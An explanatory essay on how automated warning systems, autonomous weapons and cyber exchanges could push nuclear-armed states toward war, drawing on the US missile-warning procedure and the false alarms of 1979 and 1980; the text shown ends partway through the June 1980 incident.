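# Automated escalation between military AI systems and the risk of nuclear war

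## How a missile warning reaches a leader

Automated escalation occurs when machines cause or speed up a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. At worst, it would end in nuclear war. The United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, and both run early warning systems, which use satellites, radars and computers to detect missile launches and report them to commanders. These arrangements carry a risk of inadvertent nuclear war. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines this as a war that a state begins because it wrongly concludes that it is under attack. Machines affect that risk because they do most of the detecting and reporting, and because armed forces are acquiring weapons that react to one another faster than people can follow.

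The US system is the easiest to describe because official papers cover it in some detail. Soviet nuclear strategy, by contrast, remains largely undocumented, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets government records declassified. Nuclear command and control (abbreviated NC3 by the US military) means the people, procedures and communications through which a government decides on nuclear use and orders it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the US system consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. They all serve the president, who, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), is the only person who can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement to do so.

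### The satellite and the radar

A ballistic missile's engines give off a large plume of heat, which infrared satellites detect almost at once. The satellites send their data to ground stations, which pass it to three command centers. One belongs to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado that warns of attacks on North America. Another belongs to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces. The third is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

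At this stage the system checks only whether the heat came from a missile, by comparing its signature with those of known missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in infrared, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an inquiry by two senators for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Less sensitive detectors would produce fewer false reports but might miss a real launch, and no setting avoids both errors. A 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, states that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

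People then check the warning. After every foreign missile launch, NORAD's command director contacts sensor sites around the world, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval lieutenant's master's thesis, describes how offices inside NORAD's mountain headquarters divided the work at the time. One office called the sensor site to ask whether its own screens showed a launch. Another compared the object with the more than 4,000 already in orbit, a third reported on solar activity, and a fourth looked for intelligence that might explain the signal, such as a scheduled test.

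Meanwhile, if there is a missile, it climbs into the view of a radar. The United States has five radar sites for this purpose, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Knight-Boyle puts their range at 3,000 miles and says they detect a missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from. The radar tracks the object itself rather than its heat, and computers use the track to work out where it will land.

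The US military calls this combination "dual phenomenology". It is useful because the two sensors fail for different reasons. Sunlight reflecting at an odd angle can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but leaves no track on a radar. A spent rocket body falling out of orbit can look like a missile on radar, as one did in October 1979, but it has no burning engine for the satellite to detect. For both sensors to report the same nonexistent missile, two unrelated errors would have to occur at the same time and roughly match on the launch point and target.

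That protection covers only the sensors. In 1980, as Hart and Goldwater describe it, most of the radars reported to NORAD alone, and NORAD's computers sent the results to the other command posts. A fault in those computers could therefore put false missiles on several screens even when every sensor was working. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes supposedly independent safeguards fail together. The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both began in equipment downstream of the sensors. The command posts also received the satellite data directly, which helped because they could compare it with what NORAD sent them.

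### Three conference calls

The command posts hold a telephone conference whenever the data show any sign of a real threat or are ambiguous. There are three levels of conference, each bringing in more senior people than the last.

The first step is a missile display conference, a call in which the duty officers assess whether the data show a threat to North America. Any of them can convene one, and NORAD's commander ends it by ruling on whether there is a threat. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 that dealt with possible threats.

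If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference follows. More people join, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. The participants discuss what kind of threat it is and what should be done now to keep US forces from being destroyed on the ground. Bomber crews may start their engines at this point. There were two such conferences in 1979 and two in the first half of 1980.

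The March 1980 conference call shows how the call can work when the missiles are real. A Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included a launch whose possible paths, as first calculated, reached Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo released by the National Security Archive, the bomber force changed its readiness and an airborne command post began to roll down the runway. The conference closed after five minutes because the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

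Only the missile attack conference brings in the president. Hart and Goldwater wrote that nobody had ever convened one, and as of 2013 Barrett and colleagues knew of none in the United States.

The sources disagree about what moves a warning from one conference to the next. In Barrett and colleagues' account, the second sensor triggers the threat assessment conference. In Marsh's account, that conference can start earlier, once the sensor site confirms what NORAD's screens show, and the second sensor then determines whether NORAD's commander reports "high" or "low" confidence. Marsh links the missile attack conference to high confidence in one passage, but a few pages later says it can go ahead with low confidence. Under a White House table of February 1977, also from the National Security Archive, the call was to become a missile attack conference immediately if the assessment was "medium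 or high". Practice quite possibly varied, and the names at least have changed since, with the 2011 instruction referring to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. Knight-Boyle, drawing on interviews with a former head of Strategic Command, describes a call that adds people from the bottom up, though in an apparent mass attack the duty officer would probably bring in the president straight away.

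Up to this point, many people can stop the process, including a radar operator who sees no missile, a duty officer who notices that two screens disagree, and NORAD's commander. Once the president is on the line, advisers can object but cannot veto a decision. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the strike options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase that stays near the president at all times. The president can also choose to wait. As soon as the president wants to discuss strikes, the Pentagon command center opens a separate "nuclear decision conference" to record and authenticate any order.

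### Launching early or waiting

A government that believes missiles are on the way has three broad choices. It can launch on warning, which means launching after one kind of sensor indicates an attack and before any warhead lands. It can launch under attack, which Marsh and Barrett et al. use to mean launching before impact but only after two independent kinds of sensor indicate an attack. Or it can ride out the attack and then decide how to retaliate.

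According to the National Security Archive, writers often use the first two of these terms interchangeably, and the Joint Chiefs once gave them identical definitions. Actual policy is even vaguer, partly on purpose. President Reagan signed a directive saying that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but should leave Soviet planners unsure of what it would do.

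The argument for launching early is that land-based missiles are vulnerable because the enemy knows where their silos are, and an attacker who expects to find the silos empty has less reason to attack. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, recommended keeping the option for this kind of deterrence. The argument against is that nobody can recall a missile, whereas bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and come back. William Odom, then an officer on the White House national security staff, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to rely on for a launch decision, and that the US missiles would be striking "empty Soviet silos" anyway.

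The two-sensor rule may not hold in a crisis. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett and colleagues' paper quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and well-known critic of these postures. By Blair's account, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them justified high confidence. Intelligence that war was likely could therefore count as one of the two before any sensor had detected anything, and a single false alarm could count as the other. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack. This seems to me the most worrying detail of the procedure, because the standard of proof drops when a false alarm is most likely to be believed.

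The 2011 instruction also permits a smaller loosening of the same kind. In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to send a missile report, which guards against sending one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may require only one action. Regional commanders, whose forces face missiles with short flight times, openly accept more false reports in exchange for speed.

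### Decision time

Decision time is the time between a credible warning and the last moment a leader could order a launch before the attack arrives. Missiles from Russian territory take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast take perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The leader has only the part of that flight time left after everyone else handling the warning has finished their work.

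Marsh estimated how much time a president would have to decide on a response. The first satellite report takes about two minutes and its evaluation another 30 seconds. A second sensor needs three to seven minutes more, so confirmation comes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. Transmitting, checking and carrying out a launch order takes at least three minutes, though Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, given the shock of receiving one. With about a minute for each conference, the president has 13.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide if the missile is land-based. If it is a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the president has at most 2.5 minutes and possibly none.

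The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports shorter estimates from other analysts, who give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Marsh's timeline doesn't include time to find the president or move him somewhere secure, which may explain part of the difference.

Barrett and colleagues adapted the following figures from an earlier model. Each entry is a best guess in minutes, with the pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets.

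| Warning | Launch under attack (two kinds of sensor) | Launch on warning (one kind) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missile | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) |
| United States, submarine missile | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) |
| Russia, land-based missile | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Russia, submarine missile | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

Waiting for the second sensor to confirm a launch takes about five minutes when the missile comes from far away, and a leader can probably spare that time. When a submarine fires from close to the coast, the wait uses up all the available time. Colonel Odom faced this shorter deadline in October 1979, when the Pentagon telephoned him at four in the morning to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The object was actually a falling rocket body. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*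 (2022) records that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

The deadline is partly a choice, however, because it binds only a government that wants to launch before the warheads land. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information, and that there is less pressure to decide quickly if enough weapons and communications would survive an attack. For example, a president who trusts the submarines to survive can wait until after the warheads land to decide.

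### Three meanings of automated escalation

People use "automated escalation" for three different things, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

Marsh describes a model by an analyst named Bereanu in which machines order a nuclear launch with no person involved. The warning and launch systems of both superpowers form a single circuit, so a false alarm on one side triggers its missiles, which set off the other side's warning system and then its missiles. Marsh replied that the real systems had no such connection, because separate computers handled warning and launch, and people judged the data at every step. The United States still says it will keep a "human in the loop" for launch decisions, a commitment that a US representative repeated in October 2025, according to the online encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

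Machines have for decades produced the warnings and advice on which people act. After the alarms of 1980, according to Time magazine, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead from time to time, but that there was no chance of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater likewise held that the country depended on computers but was not controlled by them. Whether that reassurance holds depends on what the people receiving the warnings can check for themselves. An operator with a second data feed and ten minutes can catch an error, but a president with three minutes and a one-line assessment has little to check it against. The president may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Newer software could catch errors sooner,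 but it could also make a wrong assessment more persuasive.

Automated escalation can also mean that conventional weapons and cyber systems fight each other at machine speed and draw in nuclear-armed states. The extreme case is a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides start or enlarge a conflict before people can intervene. This is dangerous even if no nuclear computer malfunctions. Hayes notes that the same satellites and ground stations serve both regional and strategic warning, so an attack on them in a conventional war could also degrade the warning of a nuclear strike. If Blair's account of the crisis rules still applies, commanders might then read the outage as the start of a nuclear strike.

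A ban on machine launch orders would not address the risks from warning computers or from clashes between drones, and a better warning computer would not slow a drone clash. The underlying risk is older than recent automation, since the missiles, the false alarms and the short deadlines all existed by 1980. The question is how much machine launch orders, warning computers and drone clashes each add to it.

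## The theory of escalation between interacting machines

A flash war would begin as a clash between drones or computer networks and would reach nuclear forces only after several more steps. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who also worked at the Pentagon, is one of the best-known writers on the idea. He compares it to financial markets, where trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he asked whether fighting could become so fast that it would "escalate in ways that humans really struggle to control".

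In outline, the full argument begins with a drone firing by mistake during a crisis. Automated defenses on the other side fire back within seconds, the first side's systems respond, and both sides take losses before any commander understands what is happening. The fighting damages a satellite or a communications network that also serves nuclear forces. The government that owns it fears a nuclear first strike, so it puts its nuclear weapons on alert or uses them.

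Nobody has seen this kind of escalation happen, so the case for it depends on whether each step would lead to the next. Five steps follow the initial mistake, and if each had a 50% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of reaching the last would be about 3%. That figure is only an illustration, and it is probably too low, because a crisis bad enough to make one step likely would make the others more likely too.

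### The first shots

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical severe crisis in which both sides have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. The software must respond to signs of attack within a split second by evading or shooting back, because a swarm that waits may not survive. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an unexpected maneuver by the other side or a malfunction could then start the shooting. In one real malfunction, in 2007, a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line.

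This mechanism requires the two forces to be within reach of each other and both sides to have authorized their machines to fire. Altmann and Sauer accept that it doesn't apply when only one side has autonomous weapons. The people controlling the other side's weapons can treat the first shot as a possible accident and wait.

Armed forces have an obvious reason to give that permission. Remote control adds up to a few seconds of signal delay, plus the operator's thinking time, and an enemy can jam the radio link. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only in "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". He conceded that the Pentagon might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate. According to Lawfare, a website on national security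 law, the current defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that this competition is not an arms race, but he still expects it to speed up warfare and weaken human control, and he worries that states which believe they are in a race will cut corners on testing. Altmann and Sauer recognize that armed forces also have a good reason to keep people involved, because an autonomous force that misidentifies its targets can destroy its own side's aircraft faster than anyone can stop it. Delegation therefore seems likely in some kinds of fighting and doubtful in others.

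### Growth and speed

Whether a few shots turn into a battle depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real forces.

If each response is 1.2 times as intense as the act that provoked it, the intensity after 20 exchanges is about 38 times what it was at the start. If each response is instead 0.9 times as intense, it falls to about an eighth of its starting level, and the conflict fades. The time between responses does not affect whether the conflict grows in either case, but it does affect whether anyone can step in. At six hours a response, 20 exchanges take five days, which gives governments time to telephone each other, investigate the first shot and order a ceasefire. At 30 seconds a response, they take ten minutes, and a duty officer may still be trying to reach someone with the authority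 to do any of that.

The two sides need not follow the same rule. If one side answers at 1.5 times the intensity it receives and the other at 0.8 times, each full round multiplies the intensity by 1.2, so the fighting grows even though one side is trying to calm it. The exchange would fade only if the restrained side answered at less than two-thirds of what it received. A state therefore can't tell whether its own weapons are safe by looking only at its own software, and its rival's software is secret. Altmann and Sauer similarly argue that nobody can know beforehand how the algorithms of two hostile armed forces will interact, because the two forces will never rehearse the encounter together.

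*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that some automation may help when one side has it but do harm when both do. Faster reactions could strengthen one state's deterrent and give its leaders more time. But if both states react at machine speed, they may lose the time they hoped to gain.

The example is simplified, since real forces run out of weapons and real responses don't follow a fixed ratio. Speed and growth may also be less separate than in the example, because a response is often smaller than the provocation when a person has paused to think. But programmers can write restraint into the rules. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that a machine has no fear or instinct for self-preservation, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Whether automation raises or lowers the ratio therefore depends on the instructions,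 and commanders are unlikely to build in restraint if they expect to lose any force that hesitates.

### Losses before anyone understands

The next step requires the exchange to do serious damage before people can stop it. Horowitz and colleagues use the engineering term "tight coupling" to describe systems in which one action sets off the next with little time or opportunity to intervene. Automation tends to tighten the coupling because it removes the pauses in which someone might notice a mistake.

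Altmann and Sauer observe that no authority above two hostile states can halt a battle between them the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once. Each state could build an off switch for its own weapons, but a commander who used it while the enemy's swarm was still attacking would probably lose their force. To halt the fighting, both sides would have to stop at nearly the same moment, which requires either a prior agreement or a working line of communication.

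Fighting between machines may not cause serious damage, though. Very small drones carry a few hundred grams of payload at most, so two swarms might destroy little besides each other. Losing several hundred cheap machines would embarrass a government without threatening it. The theory depends on larger weapons, targets that matter more than the drones, or a cyberattack that spreads beyond where it started.

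### Entanglement and inadvertent escalation

A local battle can reach nuclear forces because conventional and nuclear forces share weapons, sensors or communications, an overlap called entanglement. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives several examples. US early warning satellites can also trigger missile defenses, so an enemy in a purely conventional war has an ordinary military reason to attack the satellites. Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships.

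Horowitz and colleagues describe how a machine could hit such a target without anyone intending it. An autonomous weapon might strike a regional command post linked to the national nuclear command. A cyber weapon that moves through networks on its own might "stumble into" a sensitive part of the enemy's nuclear system. They also consider sabotage by a third country, which could hack one side's autonomous weapons and turn them on new targets, hoping to make its two rivals fight. During heavy fighting, the victim would have very little time to work out who was responsible.

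Attacks on shared systems can also cause inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. This can happen without any malfunction. For example, a commander might order an attack on a radar to protect bombers without knowing that the radar also warns of nuclear missiles.

The political scientist Barry Posen set out three causes of inadvertent escalation in a 1991 book, and *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies them to AI. Posen starts with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. Johnson argues that AI makes this worse by improving conventional weapons that could find and destroy nuclear forces. A state may regard its own weapons as defensive, but its rival has to consider what they could do.

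Posen also blamed the fog of war, the confusion about what is happening and why. Here Johnson emphasizes how much information leaders now receive and how easily other states or private groups can plant false reports. This is a plausible danger in a crisis, but it has little to do with weapons reacting to one another, since a faked report of a nuclear detonation could mislead a leader even if no drones were flying.

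The last of Posen's causes, offensive military doctrine, is the one most closely connected with entanglement. Johnson describes a possible war between the United States and China in which US forces favor strikes on the enemy's command systems, China keeps its nuclear and conventional missiles mixed together, and both countries prefer to use cyber weapons early. An attack meant to blind China's conventional missiles could then look like the start of an attempt to disarm its nuclear ones. This scenario hardly depends on AI, which mostly makes the attack faster and perhaps makes commanders more confident that it will work.

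Damage leads to further escalation only if the state under attack notices that a system has failed, blames the enemy rather than a technical fault, and concludes that the enemy wanted to weaken its nuclear forces. A state with spare satellites and independent radars can check these judgments, but under the old US crisis rules that Blair described, the people checking might start by presuming an attack.

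Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement that would limit or prevent encounters between autonomous forces and exclude nuclear weapons as targets. This would interrupt escalation near its start and again in the middle. They doubt that any state with such weapons would sign, because it would give up too much military capability. A narrower deal covering only nuclear command systems would require states to give up less, and Johnson suggests a ban on attacking them. Entanglement makes even that ban hard to keep, because a promise to spare nuclear communications also protects the conventional forces that use them.

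### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A damaged satellite is dangerous mainly because of what its owner expects to happen next. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who became one of the most influential nuclear strategists, examined how fear of attack could build. In his problem, two governments each fear that the other will attack, and each knows that the other's fear gives it a reason to strike first. That knowledge makes each side more afraid, which gives the other more reason to fear it. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who both understood it.

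A simplified calculation, which is not Schelling's model, shows how the compounding works. Suppose that in a crisis each side starts by estimating the chance of a surprise attack at 2%, and that any rise in one side's estimate raises the other's by half as much. The rises get smaller, and both estimates settle at 4%. If each rise produces another that is 90% as large, they settle at 20%. If each rise produces one just as large, the estimates keep climbing until one side attacks. These numbers are also invented, but the calculation illustrates why the same damaged satellite might cause irritation between one pair of states and panic between another.

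The strength of the feedback depends largely on how much a state gains by striking first, an advantage Schelling called a "premium on haste" in later work. If a state can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, its rival gains little by attacking first, and neither state has much reason to act on its fears. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a December 1960 magazine article on accidents, false alarms and deliberate mischief, therefore called for forces that could survive an attack and would not have to be launched as soon as a warning came.

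Autonomous weapons could increase the incentive to act quickly. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms favor whoever attacks first because they are cheap, put no soldiers at risk, and can attack from so many directions that defenses struggle to cope. The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones in October 2016. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack nuclear delivery systems directly, or target antennas, sensors and air intakes. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming an enemy this way, but think the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

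Machines probably could not disarm a major nuclear power. Horowitz and colleagues break the hunt for missile submarines into steps. The attacker has to detect a submarine, identify it, locate it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and water restricts communication to short distances and low data rates. An attacker would also have to complete every step for every submarine at nearly the same time, or the surviving boats would take countermeasures. Mobile missile launchers on land are easier to see, but they can move before a strike lands, and even one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

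Those judgments date from 2019, and AI has improved greatly since then. But Horowitz reached much the same view in a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, because the obstacles include batteries, underwater communication and the travel time of weapons as well as the quality of the algorithms. He accepts that the risk would grow if these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

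But a state can fear a capability that doesn't exist. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate US military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government with such fears might raise its alert level or give officers in the field the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Either step would protect it against a disarming strike that may be impossible, but would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

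### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In most versions of the theory, a person still makes the last decision, though popular accounts sometimes suggest otherwise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’*, a 2023 article about a short film set in 2032, warns that AI systems inside the nuclear commands of rival states could push each other to new extremes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes a view that seems closer to how governments behave. It argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, but that machine speed, miscalculation and arms races could make people more likely to choose war.

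To use nuclear weapons, a leader would have to believe that waiting was worse. This could happen if the leader expected to lose the weapons, which strategists call "use it or lose it" pressure, or if conventional forces were collapsing so quickly that defeat seemed certain. Horowitz and colleagues emphasize the second danger. A government that can't follow the pace of a battle may not know how close it is to losing, and it might escalate early for fear of missing its chance.

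Horowitz gives a good reply in his later article. Plans for using nuclear weapons already assume that a conventional war has gone badly wrong and that leaders have little time, so a fast defeat would not be a wholly new problem. He thinks states that are sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have little reason to accept unreliable automation, while more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find it more tempting. If he is right, the danger will be greatest where governments already feel least secure, and averages across all nuclear powers will be of little use in measuring it.

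An alert is much easier to imagine than a launch. A government can order one as a precaution and cancel it later, but its rival will see bombers dispersing or missile launchers leaving their garrisons and may order an alert of its own. The two states then face Schelling's problem again, with people supplying the feedback by reacting to each other's alerts.

### Weapon speed against decision speed

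A strong objection to the idea of a flash war is that faster decisions do not make missiles or ships faster. A ship may need days to reach a battle. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a computer that chooses a response in one second usually gains nothing over a person who takes five minutes. Waiting also lets other sensors confirm or refute the warning. Runaway exchanges should therefore occur only where deciding takes longer than striking, as in cyberattacks, electronic jamming, laser weapons and drone fights at close range.

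This seems correct, if incomplete, and it rules out the most dramatic versions of the theory. Two fleets on opposite sides of an ocean can't fight 20 rounds in ten minutes, whatever software they carry. The worked example's 30-second response time is realistic only if the forces are already close together or are fighting through computer networks.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, accepts that physics limits the speed of war but argues that a flash war can make a slower war more likely. In his example, a cyber exchange accidentally spreads into parts of a nuclear command system, and the side whose system was breached misreads the intrusion as preparation for a first strike. The cyber damage happens within minutes and leaders then spend hours or days deciding what it meant, so the danger does not depend on missiles moving quickly.

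The theory survives in Ruhl's reply, but it now depends mostly on entanglement and on how people interpret an ambiguous attack, and much less on machines responding to each other's attacks. The slower second stage also gives the other government time to explain itself, unless the cyber exchange has cut the communications it would use. However, Work named cyber and electronic warfare as the areas where the United States would let machines act on their own, and those are the same areas where the objection still allows for a runaway exchange.

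Slow weapons can also create risks. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Russia's planned nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, would need about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York at its reported top speed. If Russia could not recall it, Russia and the United States might agree to stop fighting during those hours but have no way to stop the torpedo.

### How machines could calm a crisis

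Automation could also make escalation less likely. When an enemy shoots down a drone, no pilot dies or needs rescuing, so a government may find it easier not to retaliate. In 2011 a US stealth drone crashed in Iran, and Iran gained sensitive technology from it, but the loss did not lead to war. If the aircraft had been crewed, Iran might have captured an American pilot, which would have been much harder for the US government to ignore.

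The same feature may also cause more incidents. Altmann and Sauer argue that leaders use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe, and they cite wargames in support. Uncrewed weapons could therefore lead to more confrontations while making each one easier to contain. In the worked example, this would mean more first shots but a lower ratio of each response to the one before it. The balance between these effects is uncertain, and it probably changes once a drone kills people or damages something important.

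Better information is the other main source of hope. Horowitz and colleagues note that modern sensors already produce more data than people can examine, and that automated processing could show leaders what an adversary's forces are doing. A government that can see no attack is coming does not have to assume the worst. If its rival knows it can see this, a surprise attack becomes less attractive. Johnson suggests that AI could help China distinguish conventional from nuclear weapons in an incoming attack, which would be especially useful because China's warning systems are less advanced than those of the United States and Russia.

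A system that tracks missile launchers well enough to reassure the state using it may also alarm the state that owns the launchers, by making them less secure. There is also no large collection of real nuclear attacks for algorithms to learn from. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated data, and its users could not be sure how it would perform in a real attack.

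Horowitz also expects trust in these systems to change with experience. People may rely on a new system too much at first and then, after some failures, too little. An officer who trusts a system too much could accept a false alarm, while one who doubts it too much could ignore a reliable system that has correctly found no attack. Militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear operations, so Horowitz sees no evidence yet that could settle whether its net effect will be good or bad.

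## The record of false nuclear alarms

No one has yet seen a flash war, but warning systems have falsely reported missiles since at least 1960, when a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) mentions that case and collects declassified papers on the more serious alarms of 1979 and 1980. In some of those, bomber crews started their engines or aircraft took off in response to a false report of an attack. False alarms are poor evidence of how drones or cyber weapons would interact, but they are much more useful for studying how a machine's mistake spreads through a nuclear command and what stops it.

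### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, which leave a president almost no time to decide. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern that matched an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. As designed, NORAD's computers automatically sent the picture to the other command posts. Officers saw it at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

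The best account of what happened next is a top-secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on twelve days later in *NORAD False Alarm*. A senior officer in the Pentagon command center convened a threat assessment conference, the level just below the one that brings in the president. Within a minute, officers in the Pentagon and Nebraska had noticed that the display did not match the sensors. The infrared satellites and the radars were all working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. In less than six minutes the conference ruled that the attack was not real, and the call never reached the president.

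By then NORAD had launched ten fighters in response to the alarm. The emergency command plane, from which a president would run a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defense secretary on board.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer timeline, in which the false data reached the live system for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack. The two timelines may measure different things, since the people on the conference call could have dismissed the attack before NORAD gave its formal assessment.

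A simulated Soviet attack certainly appeared on NORAD's live warning screens, but the cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Pentagon told reporters that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. That account is probably wrong in its details, and the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD was using software that simulated an attack to test its computers, and the simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. In a March 1980 letter released by the Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

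NORAD was running such tests on its working computers because it had not received the money it requested for a separate test machine. It got one after the alarm. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, put the cost of the new test site at $16 million.

Accounts also differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, and some of what the government wrote about this alarm was wrong. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, which had not happened. But Brown's denial was specific and secret, and he made it within two weeks of the event, so it deserves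 more weight than an article written 40 years later.

An automated check of the display against the satellite and radar data could have flagged the mismatch almost at once, instead of leaving officers to notice it. But software that automatically dispersed bombers or prepared missiles whenever the display showed a mass attack would have done so here, because the simulation was meant to look like one.

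The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm in the American press and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reports that nobody had told the top US leaders particularly worried him. The US replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting and the Soviet worry reasonable. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

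### More test data, and a 46-cent chip

Brown had also assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, during trials of a California radar that was not yet in service, the radar's computer classified a simulated missile as a real one. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch incorrectly during another test, and the station transmitted the test data as real. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in their memo, while the Pentagon's research chief, in an accompanying memo, blamed a mistaken instruction from the United States.

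No forces moved on either day. A general was monitoring each test, and NORAD had told all participants about the second test 72 hours beforehand, so they recognized the error immediately. More automatic checks might have helped with the switch, but the radar error was itself a failure of automatic sorting.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, traces the next alarms to a small computer at NORAD that prepared warning data for the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

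On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen in Nebraska showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when the same screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 within seconds. Strategic Air Command ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes into the incident, its screen showed 2,020 more missiles. The Pentagon's screen first showed an attack after 12 minutes, and soon showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

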